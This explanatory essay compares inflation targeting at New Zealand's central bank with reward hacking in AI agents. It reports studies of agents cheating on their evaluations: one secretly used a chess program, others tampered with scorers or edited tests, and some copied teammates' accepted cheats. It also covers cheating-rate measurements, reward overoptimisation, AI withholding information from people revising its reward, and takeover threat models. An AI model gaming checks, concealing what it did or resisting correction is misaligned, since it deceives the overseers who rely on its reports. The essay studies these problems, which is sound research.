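| Its authors can't foresee everything | Side effects that nobody considered | The Bank could not say in advance which price shocks to exclude |
| Some aims are hard to put into enforceable terms | Goals that no known training method can teach | The employment objective had no numerical target |
| Its authors plan to revise it | Designers improve the reward after seeing results | The minister and each new governor signed an agreement |
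| Someone else will fill the gaps | A third party judges unclear cases | Non-executive directors judged whether a miss was excusable |

A human contract also has implied terms. If a company pays workers for each box they carry across a room and a vase appears in the way, they will walk around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the workers know that a court or their employer would hold them responsible for breaking one, and that they would feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Brash's directors could ask whether he had acted sensibly because everyone involved had a similar idea of sensible policy.

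Designers can sometimes fill a gap by explaining what they meant. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, and the definition may also have alerted the model to what the test was about, but some apparent cheating evidently starts with an unclear instruction.

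In other cases a clear instruction isn't enough. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against special cases, and most of them broke it after seeing a teammate do so without penalty. Telling them that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna.

An agent also has less reason to cheat if it loses little by admitting failure. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, which had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play chess and noughts and crosses against a computer, reports that the models cheated less when they had a workable alternative and more as the drawbacks of that alternative grew. Brash could report inflation of 2.2%, explain it and keep his job. A training reward that gives nothing for an honest report of failure lacks this option. Designers could add it by giving some reward for correctly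 saying that a task is impossible.

Revising an agent's goal works only if the agent accepts the change. In the Reserve Bank of Australia speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, the speaker recalls concluding from earlier research that inflation is likely to be better under "goal dependence and instrument independence", meaning that somebody else sets the central bank's goal and the bank chooses how to reach it. New Zealand's minister could rewrite the target because the Bank had no lawful way to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an advanced AI system might withhold information from the people revising its reward, or otherwise influence them, to keep its existing reward. One proposed remedy is to leave the system uncertain about the true reward, so that it treats corrections as useful information. They describe the work on this as mainly theoretical.

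The second half of the Australian formula, the freedom to choose the means, is riskier for AI. A government can give a central bank this freedom because the bank has few means available and people know roughly what they do. A coding agent has many more, including editing the tests used to judge its code.

### How often agents cheat now

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 20 models as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

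| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models that anyone can download scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

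All the models faced the same scenarios, so the gap must come from the models, not from how their work was measured. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are 55 percentage points apart. CyberScoop reports that the British tests also found no link between cheating and capability, and that the researchers suspected training methods. The nearest equivalent in monetary policy is Rogoff's proposal to choose the right governor instead of writing a better contract. The results therefore give little direct support to any of the four suggestions. They show that what a model has learned before it is given a target matters at least as much as how people set and check the target.

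A low score is encouraging, but it averages scenarios that call for different remedies. Guarding the scorer would prevent tampering, for example, but wouldn't protect another team's file. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which follows the advice about measurement. But developers can now compete on a published cheating rate, and they could train models to look good on similar tests. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

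Evaluators usually rely on people or AI judges to detect cheating, but both can be unreliable, as Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) point out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They plant known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

In ordinary use, however, people complain more about other failures than about reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users are more likely to notice a deleted file than a rigged test. Still, many of the complaints resemble harmful side effects, like the broken vase, more than gaming of a measure, like the lamp under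 the thermometer.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Gray Swan's rates are for individual models. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them GPT-5.6 Luna, to test what happens when agents can see one another's work. Teams shared a record of submitted code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted each piece. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record.

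Agents learned from the record that cheating was possible and that the system allowed it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

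Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

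Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that in another study a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results can't show how often such outbreaks start on their own.

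These experiments support keeping the check separate from the agent. They also show that the first mistaken approval does the most harm, because many other copies of the agent can find the approved method in the records and reuse it. New Zealand's Reserve Bank excluded oil prices from its target in 1990 without a comparable effect, because there were no copies of the Bank to search its records for methods.

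### How much optimisation a learned reward can bear

A central bank's policy committee chooses among a handful of interest rates, while AI training and selection can try thousands or millions of possibilities. This difference alone could determine whether a flawed measure does harm.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. They let a large reward model play the part of human judges, so that its score counted as true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its choices and served as the proxy. The researchers then used the proxy for best-of-n selection, with n as high as 60,000. True quality followed the formula

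R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in true quality, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The constants α (alpha) and β (beta) stand for the initial benefit of selection and the harm that eventually overtakes it. For selection from n answers, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

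| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance moved (d) | Gain in true quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Someone choosing from five answers would find the proxy useful and see no sign of trouble. With 60,000 answers to choose from, the same proxy picks worse answers than it did with five, although the proxy score has kept rising. The formula, fitted using up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

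The decline also rules out the mild case, in which errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality. The decline did not come noticeably sooner when a larger model produced the answers, but a reward model trained on more data held up better.

Later work has made the role of data more exact. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model the gain in true quality is limited to roughly

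σ√(2 × min{K, ln(pM)})

- σ (sigma) is the spread of true quality among possible answers.
- K is the distance from the original model, on the scale of d squared.
- M is the number of comparisons behind the reward.
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If K is smaller, more optimisation helps. Once K passes ln(pM), there is nothing more to learn from the data, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

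The three researchers tested the predicted effect of data using a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the judge. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose with the square root of ln M, as predicted, even when random noise reversed a third of the judge's choices. Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

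Some methods train a system directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods also over-optimise, and that quality, as judged by GPT-4, fits the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. In that formula, the harm grows with the logarithm of d instead of with d itself.

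*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is too strong for the narrow setting that Aouad and colleagues studied, where the amount of data gives a fair idea of how much optimisation is safe. But Aouad and colleagues' experiments had a judge whose scores counted as the truth by definition. Developers of general-purpose systems have no such judge, so Maier and colleagues' conclusion is better supported there. Under the power-law errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider, safely keeping only the top 1% of options would require a correlation of 0.99995 between the measure and the goal.

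### What a central bank cannot do

No one optimised for New Zealand's inflation target as strongly as an AI system could optimise for its reward, and the Reserve Bank differed from an AI system in other ways that protected the inflation figure.

The Bank had few instruments, mainly an interest rate and some influence over the currency. It could still push inflation down too hard or in a harmful way, as it did in the mid-1990s, but there were few enough ways to do this that critics could list them. But central banks are not inherently weak. Tucker (2022), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, calls their latent capabilities "extraordinary" and insists that elected politicians must decide how much of them to use. Central banks are restrained partly by law and custom. Developers can similarly restrict an AI agent's tools, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also under restrictions.

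The Bank also acted slowly and in public. It changed policy every few weeks or months, published its reasons, and waited up to two years for the full effect, which gave economists time to object and governments time to write new clauses. It kept the Monetary Conditions Index for 21 months, a long time for the exporters it hurt, but long enough for everyone to see the flaw. Brash had to defend a miss of 0.2 points before a board. By contrast, an AI agent can take thousands of steps before anyone reads what it did. When the British researchers challenged models about breaking the rules, fewer than half replied that it was wrong, according to CyberScoop.

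Perhaps the largest difference is that the Bank's staff already wanted low inflation, so the target served to focus their work, whereas a training reward helps to form a system's aims. Meeting the target once through a flattering exclusion would not have changed Brash's character, but training that rewards a cheat makes the system more likely to cheat again. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Officials who see a flaw in an inflation target can still fix it, even after some years of poor policy, but a flawed reward can produce a system that is less inclined to help anyone find the flaw.

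Some arguments about AI concern optimisers far stronger than any that exist. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would lead to human extinction. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but describes what a model would need to contain to test the usual argument for it. The agent in the model must be able to alter almost anything around it, including whatever people use to restrain it, or to get around its restraints in some other way, such as acting through others, copying itself or doing things its designers did not foresee. A central bank partly fits this description, since it acts through other people and sometimes gets results it did not expect. But it can't dismantle the economy to make the inflation figure more certain, and no bank has come close to pursuing 2%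 inflation to the extreme. Central banks' record is therefore not evidence for or against the hypothesis.
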